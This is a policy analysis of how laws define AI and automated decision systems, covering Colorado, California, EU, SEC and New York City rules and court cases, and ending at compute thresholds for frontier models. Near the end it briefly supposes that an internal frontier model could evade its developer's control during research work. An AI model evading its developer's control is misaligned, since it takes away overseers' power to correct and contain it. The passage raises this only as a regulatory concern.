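Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in federally funded health programmes. The US health department's 2024 rule under that section applies to "patient care decision support tools", which it defines as automated or non-automated tools that support clinical decisions, so even a paper flowchart counts. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

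A formula for kidney function that many US hospitals used until about 2021 shows the benefit of this wording most clearly. It multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, which made the patient's kidneys look healthier and could delay a transplant referral. A doctor could work it out on a pocket calculator, so a rule limited to AI might easily not have covered it. The rule's term does not cover billing or scheduling software, although the general ban on discrimination still applies to it.

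The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" before sale. Legislators replaced the European Commission's 2021 wording, "AI systems", with this narrower term.

The regulation plainly requires the outside assessment for a camera that stops a robot arm when a person comes near, if the camera's neural network keeps learning in the factory. The requirement is less clear if the network stops learning before sale, because "self-evolving" suggests continuing change, while "partially" may be wide enough to include learning during development. The EU's AI Act avoids this doubt by making adaptiveness optional. Singling out machines that change fits the OECD's concern about adaptiveness, but a network that no longer learns can also fail when it meets something new, such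 as a worker in unfamiliar clothing. A simple light barrier that stops the arm is not "self-evolving", though it must still meet the regulation's general safety requirements.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed the broadest term, "covered technology", in July 2023. It proposed that brokers and investment advisers identify, and then eliminate or neutralise, conflicts of interest in their use of this technology with investors. The term included any algorithm, model, correlation matrix or similar method that predicts, guides or directs investment behaviour. The SEC explained that this included a spreadsheet an adviser uses to recommend a mix of assets based on past correlations. The term did not cover a web page that only shows an account balance.

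SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce objected that the term covered ordinary spreadsheets and formulas. Her criticism has force because the proposal imposed demanding duties on whatever the term covered, whereas the health department requires only reasonable efforts. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with more than a dozen others, so the definition may not have been the reason. Brokers must still act in their retail customers' best interest when they recommend investments, and advisers owe their clients a duty of loyalty, whatever tools they use to produce the advice.

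### One definition or several

The OECD's case for one definition across borders also applies across industries. With a shared definition, a company that sells one tool to hospitals, insurers and employers could keep a single list of its AI systems for every regulator. At a June 2026 meeting, the lawyer Fred Karlinsky told the NAIC group that some in the insurance industry prefer the National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition.

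Separate definitions can also leave gaps. A general AI law may exempt an industry that has its own regulator, as Colorado's 2024 act did with insurers and some health providers. If the industry's rule defines AI more narrowly, a product can fall outside both.

Regulators can still read the same definition differently. Nevada adopted the NAIC bulletin in February 2024, and a Nevada regulator maintains that generalized linear models (GLMs) are not AI. The NAIC's own draft uses the same definition but counts them as AI.

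Cavello and colleagues assume in their handbook that the right definition depends on context. They also give a practical reason to define software by its use. After ChatGPT appeared, the OECD and others had to revise definitions based on what AI can do, but wording based on automated decisions needed no update. The term in the section 1557 rule should last for the same reason.

Sector definitions carry a different risk, that each industry bargains for its own exceptions. The EU's insurance supervisor has also considered a carve-out for GLMs. Sadkin thinks that sorting models by technique wastes regulators' effort and that scrutiny should depend on risk. Edin Imsirovic of the insurance rating agency AM Best made a similar point to the NAIC group in August, saying that the labels predictive, generative and agentic (able to carry out a series of steps alone) do not show how much is at stake.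 An agentic tool that makes small, narrowly defined changes to policies may need less oversight than one that pays claims.

It is probably better to use a shared definition for inventories and statistics, and to base duties on what the software does in each industry. SB 1120 comes close to this, since it keeps California's common definition of AI but its duties do not depend on it. The approach works less well for products that no older sector law anticipated. California, for instance, had to write a separate law for companion chatbots. That law, in force since January 2026, includes duties to disclose that the chatbot is not human and to prevent content that encourages suicide.

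## Court cases over who and what is covered

No court appears to have ruled on what "infers" means in a law that uses the OECD's wording. The lawsuits so far have been about free speech, discrimination, a state's power over companies outside its borders, and a disputed phone bill in Bulgaria.

### xAI's challenge to Colorado's act

In the main US case, *xAI v. Weiser*, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court on 9 April 2026 to block the state's 2024 act before it took effect on 30 June. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims. The vagueness claim is the closest to a dispute over definitions. Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, a law is invalid if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it as they please.

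In the introduction to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI argues that the act fails to define three terms adequately: "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination". The list does not include "artificial intelligence system" on its own, the term that Colorado took from the OECD, or the verb "infers" in that term's definition. In the vagueness claim, xAI asks whose perception counts when the act protects people's "perceived" race or religion, and whether "historical discrimination" includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century. It also objects to undefined standards such as "reasonable care".

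xAI does attack the "high-risk" category, but only the part about decisions. The act covered a system that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one, and any AI output used as a basis for the decision was enough. xAI calls this "so amorphous it encompasses virtually all uses of AI systems". That is a better argument that the act was too broad than that it was vague. A manager who asks Grok, xAI's large language model, to summarise fifty CVs and then hires from the summaries has plainly used its output as a basis for the decision. It is less clear what happens if the manager then reads all fifty CVs anyway.

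Attacking the word "infers" would have been awkward for xAI, because its complaint contrasts conventional software, in which programmers write out every rule, with AI systems that learn patterns from data. Recital 12 of the EU AI Act separates AI from other software in much the same way, and Grok clearly counts as AI under that distinction.

### Why a challenger concedes coverage

xAI pleaded that Grok is a high-risk AI system and that xAI is a "developer" under the act, whereas a company accused of breaking a rule usually denies that the rule applies to it. xAI did so because US federal courts decide only actual disputes, so a plaintiff must show that the law harms it or is about to, a requirement called standing. A company that sues before a law is enforced must show that the law arguably covers its conduct and that it has good reason to fear enforcement. If xAI had said that Grok was not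 covered, the judge would have had grounds to dismiss the case.

The word "arguably" leaves some room for a lender using the hand-built credit scorecard to plead that its table of points might be an AI system, that the state might sue, and that no ordinary reader could tell whether it is one. The court might then have to consider whether "infers" is too vague. But in *United States v. Williams* (2008), which xAI itself cites for the vagueness test, the Supreme Court said that close cases can arise under virtually any statute and that this does not make a statute vague. A judge could find the core meaning of "infers" clear enough without deciding whether it covers the scorecard.

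Because xAI conceded coverage, the case also does not test who counts as the developer when someone builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model. xAI pleaded that Grok is high-risk because customers use it for consequential decisions, giving the examples of mortgage brokers who use it to speed up underwriting and recruiters who use it to screen CVs. It could have argued that it supplies a model, and that whoever builds a hiring tool on Grok is the developer of the high-risk system.

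xAI's complaint is more about where the act applied than about which software it covered. The act protected Colorado residents wherever they were. xAI gives the example of a healthcare company with no offices in Colorado that uses Grok at a clinic in another state. One medical decision there about a visiting Coloradan could make xAI liable. xAI argues that the Constitution forbids a state to regulate such out-of-state dealings directly. It has to argue narrowly, because in a 2023 case about pork sales the Supreme Court declined to bar every state law that has effects elsewhere. If the argument succeeded, it would threaten any state AI law that protects residents outside the state, however that law defined AI.

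### The Justice Department and the pause

On 24 April the US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues at the law firm Jenner & Block (2026), the government relied only on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It argued that Colorado's act pushed companies to discriminate, because they could be liable for unequal results, and that it also permitted discrimination through an exemption for efforts to increase diversity. Neither argument depends on what counts as AI.

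Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the state. According to HR Dive (2026), xAI was to file a new motion or an amended complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting implementing rules or a new law. The judge did not rule on the act's validity. Weiser defended the act reluctantly, and the complaint quotes him as saying in August 2025 that it was "really problematic" and needed fixing.

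Colorado then replaced the act with a law on automated decision-making technology, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described the old act as repealed by mid-July. The lawsuit was still under way in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Mills also describes enforcement of the new law as suspended, which is doubtful because the April order concerned the old act. A court now has little reason to interpret the repealed definition, so the case will probably end or become a challenge to the new law.

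xAI has also sued Minnesota over its ban on software that makes realistic nude images of real people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only free-speech claims there. In September the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and xAI appealed.

### Cases that never need the definition

People harmed by software can often sue without proving that it is AI. The xAI complaint cites three such cases, all under discrimination laws from the 1960s. They concerned a landlord's tenant-screening score, an insurer's fraud filter, and, in *Mobley v. Workday*, software that screens job applicants.

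The parties in *Mobley* disputed who is covered. Federal employment law applies to employers, and Workday is a software vendor that does not hire the applicants it screens. In July 2024 the judge let the claim proceed on the theory that a vendor can act as the employer's agent when the employer hands the screening over to it. The ruling did not depend on whether Workday's software "infers" anything. Because these older laws protect applicants, the people with the strongest reason to sue seldom give a judge cause to interpret the OECD's wording.

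### Two references from Sofia

A national court that is unsure what an EU law means can pause its case, refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice, and then decide the case in light of the answers. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identifies two references from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria as the first to invoke the AI Act's substantive provisions.

The first, case C-806/24, began when the phone company Yettel sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer argued that Yettel's automatic fee calculation fell under Article 86(1) of the AI Act, the right to an explanation of certain decisions. The Sofia court sent the EU Court of Justice 17 questions on 25 November 2024, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24,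 YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) reproduces them. In several, the court asks whether the customer may know which algorithm and parameters produced an invoice. In another, it asks whether a judge may demand the source code and "black box data". Many concern only consumer law, such as whether a cancellation charge may be based on the standard monthly fee when the customer had signed up at a discount.

The Sofia court does not ask in any of its 17 questions whether the billing software is an AI system. It writes of "artificial intelligence or another automated system" as if either were enough, but Article 86(1) applies only to decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. If the software multiplies minutes by a price and adds a monthly fee, it follows rules that people wrote, and recital 12 excludes it. Billing phone customers is also not on the Act's high-risk list, so the Court could reject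 the customer's reliance on Article 86 without discussing the word "infers".

The Sofia court sent a second request in the same dispute in July 2025. The Court of Justice dismissed it on 18 December as manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). In May 2026 Smith treated the first request as still undecided and thought that neither Bulgarian case could succeed under Article 86, "at least not yet".

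The other reference, C-245/25, bears more directly on the definition. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) describes a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers in which a court-appointed expert used software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The first of the ten questions is whether a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" is a high-risk AI system when a judgment will rest on the expert's report.

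EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, focuses on who uses the software. The Act's high-risk list covers AI used by or on behalf of a judicial authority to interpret facts and law. An expert is not a judicial authority, so a literal reading excludes the program. But EU Law Radar points out that the Court rejected a similar division of labour in the SCHUFA case on credit scores. By that reasoning, coverage would depend on how strongly the judge relies on the simulation.

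But the program must first be an AI system. A simulator that works out speeds from skid marks and the laws of motion resembles a traditional weather forecast, which can fall outside the definition. A simulator trained on records of past crashes would probably be covered. The Sofia court's phrase includes both kinds of software, so the Court of Justice could explain the difference. The Court of Justice could also avoid the subject, because the Sofia court also asks whether it may seek an interpretation of provisions that do not yet apply.

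### Who has the last word

In the EU, the Court of Justice has the final say, as the European Commission acknowledges. A company that disagrees with the Commission's paragraph on regression cannot simply ask the Court to correct it. The question has to arise in a dispute before a national court, which may refer it to the Court of Justice. A country's highest courts generally must refer such a question unless the answer is already clear. The Court's interpretation then binds courts in all 27 member states. If it held in a Dutch case that fitting weights to past loans is inference, lenders in Poland would have to accept this too.

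The Court looks at an act's purpose as well as its words. A lender's opponents could cite the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights to counter the Council's aim of excluding simpler software. They could also cite SCHUFA, which suggests that the Court would be wary of a reading that lets companies avoid the Act by changing who sets a scorecard's cut points.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about fishing rules, the US Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts had since 1984 accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now find the best reading themselves. An agency's expertise can still persuade them, and Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term.

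If an agency announced that a hand-built scorecard is AI under the 2020 federal definition, a judge who thought the words "in an automated manner" excluded it would not have to defer to the agency. Congress could avoid this by stating in a statute that the agency decides which software counts as AI.

*Loper Bright* does not govern how state courts read state laws. The Illinois Supreme Court has the final say on what "infers" means in the Illinois employment law, and the Texas Supreme Court has the final say on the same verb in the Texas act. The US Supreme Court can strike down a state law that violates the Constitution, but it cannot override a state supreme court's interpretation of that state's law. Two states could therefore give the OECD's wording different meanings, and no higher court could resolve the difference. A federal judge in a case like xAI's has to follow the state's highest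 court or, if that court has not ruled, predict how it would rule.

### What a test case would need

National courts do not appear to have ruled on the definition. A ruling on "infers" requires software that may or may not meet the definition, a legal duty that depends on whether it does, and someone who gains by arguing the point. Meinel and colleagues found many doubtful cases when they applied the EU definition to real examples, but disputes are scarcer. The Commission and national authorities started enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), but market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products under the Act, have little reason to classify a scorecard or a benefits engine until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

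The first EU test case might involve a customer-service chatbot that follows a fixed menu of questions and prepared replies. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI already applies. A company fined for breaching it might first argue that any customer could see the chatbot was a machine. It could also argue that the chatbot is not an AI system because its staff wrote every rule.

The benefits engine would make a better test case, because its use is high-risk and a court could not resolve the matter as easily as in Yettel. A claimant seeking an explanation under Article 86 would argue that the engine infers, and the agency would argue that the engine only applies conditions that officials wrote.

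Illinois is the most likely place for an early American ruling because its employment law uses the word "infers" and is part of a statute that lets individuals bring claims. An applicant could complain that an employer gave no notice of a screening tool, and the employer could reply that a recruiter had typed in the filter by hand. Fewer disputes will reach a judge in Texas, where only the attorney general can enforce the AI act and a company has 60 days to fix a problem after receiving a notice of violation.

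The plaintiff will need records of how the developers built the software, since a finished scorecard does not show who or what set its points. American plaintiffs can usually force a company to hand them over before trial. In the EU this depends largely on national procedure, so the question about source code in Yettel also matters for cases that are not about phone bills. A national court that refers a case to the Court of Justice would also have to describe how the software was developed, or risk having its request dismissed like the second one in Yettel. References usually take more than a year, so the Court of Justice is unlikely to settle the status of credit scorecards before 2029.

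## Laws that cover decisions instead of technology

Some laws cover software because of how an organisation uses its output, regardless of how the software works. They apply to programs that help decide whether a person gets a job, a home, a loan or a similar opportunity. Legislators usually call these programs automated decision systems or automated decision-making technology (ADMT). A borrower who relies on one of these laws doesn't have to find out whether an analyst or an algorithm set the points on the lender's scorecard. A dispute is more likely to be about how much the score influenced the lender's decision.

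### From federal bills to state laws

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in Congress in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its first definition of an AI system. Their bill covered any "computational process" that makes a decision, or helps people make one, and affects consumers. The process could use machine learning, statistics or AI but didn't have to, so hand-written rules could also qualify. Companies with revenue above $50 million, or with data on more than a million people, would have had to assess their high-risk systems for accuracy, bias, privacy and security.

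The sponsors rewrote the bill in 2022. The new version defined an automated decision system as software or a process that uses computation and whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". Because this definition is extremely broad, the bill limited its main duties to "critical decisions", those that significantly affect a person's access to things such as education, work, housing, credit or health care. It also excluded "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting, networking and data storage. Congress passed neither version, but state drafters later used the same combination of a broad description of software, a list of decisions and a list of exclusions.

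Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to the government's own departments, similarly covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers. It lists rule-based systems and regression among the techniques.

### Colorado's replacement act

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's 2024 act, which used the OECD wording, but complained that it created a "complex compliance regime" and later set up a working group to revise it. On 14 May 2026 he signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which repealed the 2024 act before it took effect and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

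The new act defines ADMT as technology that "processes personal data and uses computation" to generate output, such as predictions, rankings or scores, that somebody uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Neither "artificial intelligence" nor "infers" appears in this definition. Most duties apply only to "covered ADMT", which materially influences a consequential decision. To do so, the output must be more than a trivial ("non-de minimis") factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

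The act's list covers decisions about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. A refusal can count, and so can a high price if it is likely to limit the person's access to the service.

A business that uses covered ADMT must give notice of it. If a decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the software's role in it. The person can then ask the business to correct wrong data and, where this is "commercially reasonable", to have a human reconsider the decision. Developers must give their customers documentation that includes the tool's known limitations.

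According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), legislators dropped the earlier act's duty of care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments. People rejected by a tool will get an explanation, but the new act doesn't require anyone to look for the kind of inequality that Alcarva found across thousands of loan applications. State discrimination law still applies, and the new act divides liability between developers and users by fault.

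Colorado's definition doesn't require machine learning, so on this point it is wider than the EU's, although the law firm describes it as leaving out many systems without machine learning. The firm also calls the new scope significantly narrower, which is true of the duties and of some excluded products. The attorney general's first draft of the implementing rules, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), includes the example of an organisation that gives home buyers grants towards closing costs. Its software finds that an applicant earns more than the programme's $75,000 limit, and an employee reviews the refusal. The organisation must send the applicant a notice, although the software only compared two numbers.

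Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms count as compliant with the act in their insurance work. The act also largely exempts most health-care organisations under federal privacy law and all FDA-regulated devices. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 a business usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before facing enforcement. Mills reports that enforcement of the new law is suspended. The April court order in xAI's lawsuit supports this, since the text quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine extends to legislation that replaces the 2024 act.

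### How much influence is enough

Whether Colorado's act applies depends heavily on the phrase "materially influence", and trade groups tried to narrow it from the start. In July, CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, objected that "non-de minimis" was a much lower threshold than California's. It wanted a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the act when a human keeps full authority over the decision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* called the definitions broader than those in California, Connecticut and the EU's privacy law.

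The attorney general's office published a revised draft on 6 October. Under the draft, the state would presume that an output influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it and it was "consistent with the outcome". A business could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the decision-maker had independently reviewed other substantial information.

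Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on the Chamber's behalf that this presumption confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool would still trigger it, so a more accurate tool would trigger it more often.

Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. A loan officer who reads an applicant's pay slips may have good reasons to refuse the loan and only happen to agree with the score. But an outsider can't tell that refusal from one where the officer copied the score. Only the lender has the records that would show the difference, which is a good reason to make the lender produce them.

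The Chamber also wanted the rules to confirm that tools applying pre-set human criteria, such as an if-then cut-off, are not covered ADMT because they exercise no discretion. The statute's definition doesn't mention discretion, so it gives this reading little support. The exclusion would also remove from coverage the tools for which the right to correct data is most useful. The act lets people correct false facts but not scores or predictions. If the grant software has recorded an income of $85,000 instead of $58,000, correcting that number changes the result.

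The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the proposed rules a positive step but objected that they were too weak. EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified on 26 October that many of the rules would allow deployers "to continue to avoid responsibility". The grounds for rebuttal could allow this, because a business would rely on records that it writes and keeps itself.

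*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, though they were not yet final in early December. In the adopted text that Staney quotes, the presumption applies when the tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the business reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". The condition that the output match the outcome seems to have been dropped, as the Chamber asked, but this makes the presumption broader. An employer can now cite a mismatch in its defence, as well as the facts that the reviewer had enough time, authority and expertise and analysed substantial information besides the output.

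In one example in the adopted rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but evidence of the manager's own review can probably rebut it. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

### California's higher bar

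California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) implement the state's consumer privacy law, and businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027. An early draft contained a definition of AI much like the OECD's, but the state's privacy agency deleted it in 2025 and kept only the term ADMT.

The technology must process personal information and use computation to replace, or "substantially replace", human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that this means deciding without human involvement, and that a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

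| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the output | More than a trivial factor, and affects the outcome | Decides without real human involvement |
| Who must comply | Developers and users of any size, including nonprofits | Businesses above a revenue or data threshold |
| Insurance and public benefits | Listed | Not listed |
| Worse prices or terms | Count if they are likely to limit access | Don't count; only providing or denying the service does |
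| Human review | After an adverse outcome, where commercially reasonable | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |

A business needs to meet only one of the California thresholds, which are annual revenue of about $28 million, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, and more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

When California's rules apply, they give people stronger rights. A person can generally refuse the automated process in advance or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. But a business can avoid having to offer these options by giving a competent employee the time and authority to check each case, which is a useful incentive if the employee actually checks.

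### Exclusions that depend on technique

A definition that refers only to computation covers so much software that drafters have to exclude some of it by name. Colorado's act excludes 14 kinds of technology, including anti-virus software and web hosting. It excludes spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and don't use machine learning, foundation models or large language models.

If a small lender keeps the hand-built scorecard in a spreadsheet and a loan officer studies the total before deciding, the act does not cover the spreadsheet. If the lender instead took the point values from a logistic regression, somebody would have to decide whether regression is machine learning, and whether a spreadsheet "uses" machine learning when another program fitted the weights a year earlier. European lenders are having much the same argument about the word "infers".

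Colorado's new act excludes calculators and databases unconditionally. The state's 2024 act excluded calculators unless they were used in a consequential decision, and California excludes such products only if they "do not replace human decisionmaking". Under Colorado's new act, a vendor could call software that adds up credit points a calculator, or software that checks stored records against an income limit a database. A court would probably reject this argument because the act lists scores as a typical output of ADMT, but a condition like California's would have prevented the argument.

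Two other exclusions matter for language models. One covers tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft material for human review. A model that shortens a CV to five lines may qualify, even though it selects the facts the recruiter sees. If it adds that the applicant is a strong match, it has made a recommendation and the exclusion no longer applies.

The other exclusion covers software that answers consumers' questions in ordinary language, like the public chatbot. It applies if nobody markets, configures or intends the software for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using its content for them. The provider writes that policy and so partly controls whether the act applies.

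The act also uses the word "inference" without defining it. It excludes narrow data-processing tasks if they generate no "prediction or inference about a consumer" and don't materially influence a decision. The missing definition matters less than in the EU, because a task that materially influences a decision isn't excluded anyway.

Technique also affects how easily a business can comply. Under the August draft, a business broke the rules if it could not accurately explain the main reasons for an adverse outcome. A lender using a scorecard can see which answers lost the applicant the most points, but the main reasons are harder to identify with a deep neural network. The draft still covered readable models, whereas the European Central Bank proposed an exemption for regression.

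### Four test systems under both laws

| System | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits engine | Probably covered if a private contractor runs it; doubtful for a government agency | Not covered |
| Hand-built credit scorecard | Covered in loan software; excluded in a spreadsheet that needs human analysis | Covered only without real human involvement, and often exempt |
| Partly automated credit scorecard | Covered in loan software; disputed in a spreadsheet | Same as the hand-built scorecard |
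| Hiring ranker | Presumed covered once the recruiter sees the ranking | Covered if the recruiter doesn't review it properly |

The benefits engine's design matters much less in Colorado than in the EU, because an expert system and a fixed sequence of conditions both compute an eligibility decision from personal data. But Colorado's act applies to a "person doing business in Colorado", and a state welfare department could argue that it isn't doing business. The legislature listed public benefits among the covered decisions, so it presumably expected the act to have some effect there, perhaps mainly on contractors.

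The October draft created another difficulty by accepting, as a ground for rebuttal, a hard cut-off that a business applied consistently. A contractor could argue that the income limit decided the claim and the software only reported the result. That argument is weak when the software made the comparison and nobody checked the income figure.

The Colorado and California laws draw the line for scorecards in a different place than the EU does. In Colorado, an analyst-binned card and a tree-binned card have the same status if they are built into the same loan software. Moving a card into a spreadsheet can change its status, though it makes no difference to the applicant. A creditor can add the information Colorado requires to the refusal notice it already sends under federal credit law, instead of writing a second one. California's privacy law doesn't apply to data that federal financial privacy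 law governs, which includes most of what a bank collects from loan applicants.

The hiring ranker best shows the difference between the two thresholds. A recruiter in each state sees a ranked list, reads every CV and interviews five people. In California, the employer has no ADMT duties if the recruiter understands the ranking and can depart from it. In Colorado, the employer must prove that this review took place. If the recruiter reads only the top ten CVs because 400 people applied, the ranking has determined the outcome for the other 390, and both laws probably apply.

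### What employers did in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to automated employment decision tools. An employer that uses one must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares selection rates between groups. If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. US employment regulators traditionally look for discrimination when the ratio falls below that level.

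Whether Local Law 144 covers a tool depends on how the tool is built and how it is used. The tool must come from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and it must produce a simplified output, such as a score, that substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision-making. The city's rules narrowed both parts. A computer must at least partly choose the inputs and their weights, which excludes a hand-built checklist. The law also applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight is therefore outside the law, and applicants cannot see how the employer weighs them.

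In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports (from under 5% of the employers) and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided that theirs didn't count. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing document is lawful or a violation. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, and the researchers suggest that employers' freedom to decide whether they are covered may be part of the reason.

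An official audit later found that the regulator had the same difficulty. The New York State Comptroller's office (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, reported that the city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools never reached the department.

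Colorado's presumption deals with part of this problem, because an employer that has seen a score can no longer simply assert that other factors mattered more. But the employer still first decides whether the act covers it, and one that wrongly decides that it isn't covered sends no notice. The attorney general would then have to find the violation without a complaint. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the act's first fiscal year, assuming the department would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee.

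### The case against defining AI

Some scholars would avoid defining AI in legislation wherever possible. The law professors Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley argue in *You Might Be a Robot* (2020) that no definition of a robot or an AI system will stay accurate, because the technology changes and the line separating it from ordinary machines and people was never clear. They advise legislators to regulate conduct instead of things ("verbs, not nouns"). Where a law has to single out robots, they would rather let courts decide case by case what counts as one than have a legislature fix a list of features.

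The best evidence for this advice comes from credit scoring. Poretschkin and Naeven's two scorecards might have different legal status in the EU, even though lenders using them would refuse credit to nearly the same people.

Laws that cover decisions also rely on vague terms, such as "materially influence" and "substantially replace". These terms shift disputes from how developers built the software to how employees used it. Use is often harder to document, because a recruiter may glance at a score without leaving any record, whereas development produces code and training records. The New York evidence suggests that companies will interpret unclear cases in their own favour, as lenders have done with the definition of AI.

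Some duties also make sense only for systems that learn. The EU requires providers of high-risk systems to check their training data for bias, but the benefits engine has no training data. A decision-based law can apply such a duty to learned systems alone, but its drafters must then describe those systems, and a phrase such as "uses machine learning" will be as open to dispute as "infers". The dispute matters less than it does in the EU, because a company that wins it escapes one duty instead of all of them. For decisions about people, the decision-based approach seems better.

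### Harms that involve no decision

The harder objection to decision-based laws is that much of the harm AI can do involves no decision about a person. For example, a chatbot can encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts without deciding anything about the teenager. Colorado's legislature passed a separate Chatbot Safety Act in the same session in which it replaced its AI act. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, operators must estimate users' ages, disclose that the user is talking to AI, protect minors from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and have a procedure for users at risk of suicide or self-harm. The act applies to "conversational artificial intelligence services", so the legislature had to use AI in a definition again after removing it from another.

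Casey and Lemley's advice works for some of these harms. Fraud laws apply to a scammer who clones a relative's voice, and a law can ban distributing fake nude images, whatever tool was used to make them. Such laws mostly punish the person who did the harm, after it has happened. They give the tool's supplier little reason to test it beforehand, unless a law also creates a duty for suppliers.

These laws leave out much of what two of the test systems can do. The small biology model can help someone make a pathogen without processing any personal data, so it isn't ADMT in either state. If the company that built the internal frontier model one day used it to rank job applicants, Colorado's act would apply to the ranking, but it would not apply if an employee used the same model to find security flaws in a hospital's network.

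## Compute thresholds for the most dangerous models

Lawmakers who want to prevent mass harm from AI mostly select models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois use 10^26.

### What a trigger for mass harm has to do

A law on credit scoring can impose its duties when a lender scores an applicant, but a law against mass harm has to impose them earlier. Before outsiders can use a model, its developer needs to find out whether it can help someone make a pathogen.

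The law also has to cover a model that the developer keeps for its own staff, because a thief could copy it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could evade its developer's control while doing research work. The trigger has to leave out ordinary software. A faulty credit scorecard can harm thousands of people, but it can't kill 50 of them at once, and requiring a bank to write a plan for its scorecard escaping human control would be pointless.

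The OECD definition covers the most dangerous models but doesn't distinguish them from other AI systems, because it has no criterion for scale or danger. Lawmakers have therefore kept the OECD wording and added a compute threshold.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the state's law on the most advanced models, requires officials to recommend updates to its thresholds every year from 2027 and lists what they must consider. Developers should, if possible, know before training whether the act will apply to them, and the test should be simple and verifiable by someone other than the developer. These requirements are sensible, but they concern administration. Under the act, officials should also keep the threshold at the frontier of AI development, which is the right place for it only if the most dangerous models are there.

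### Two legal definitions of the harm

SB 53 calls the harm "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
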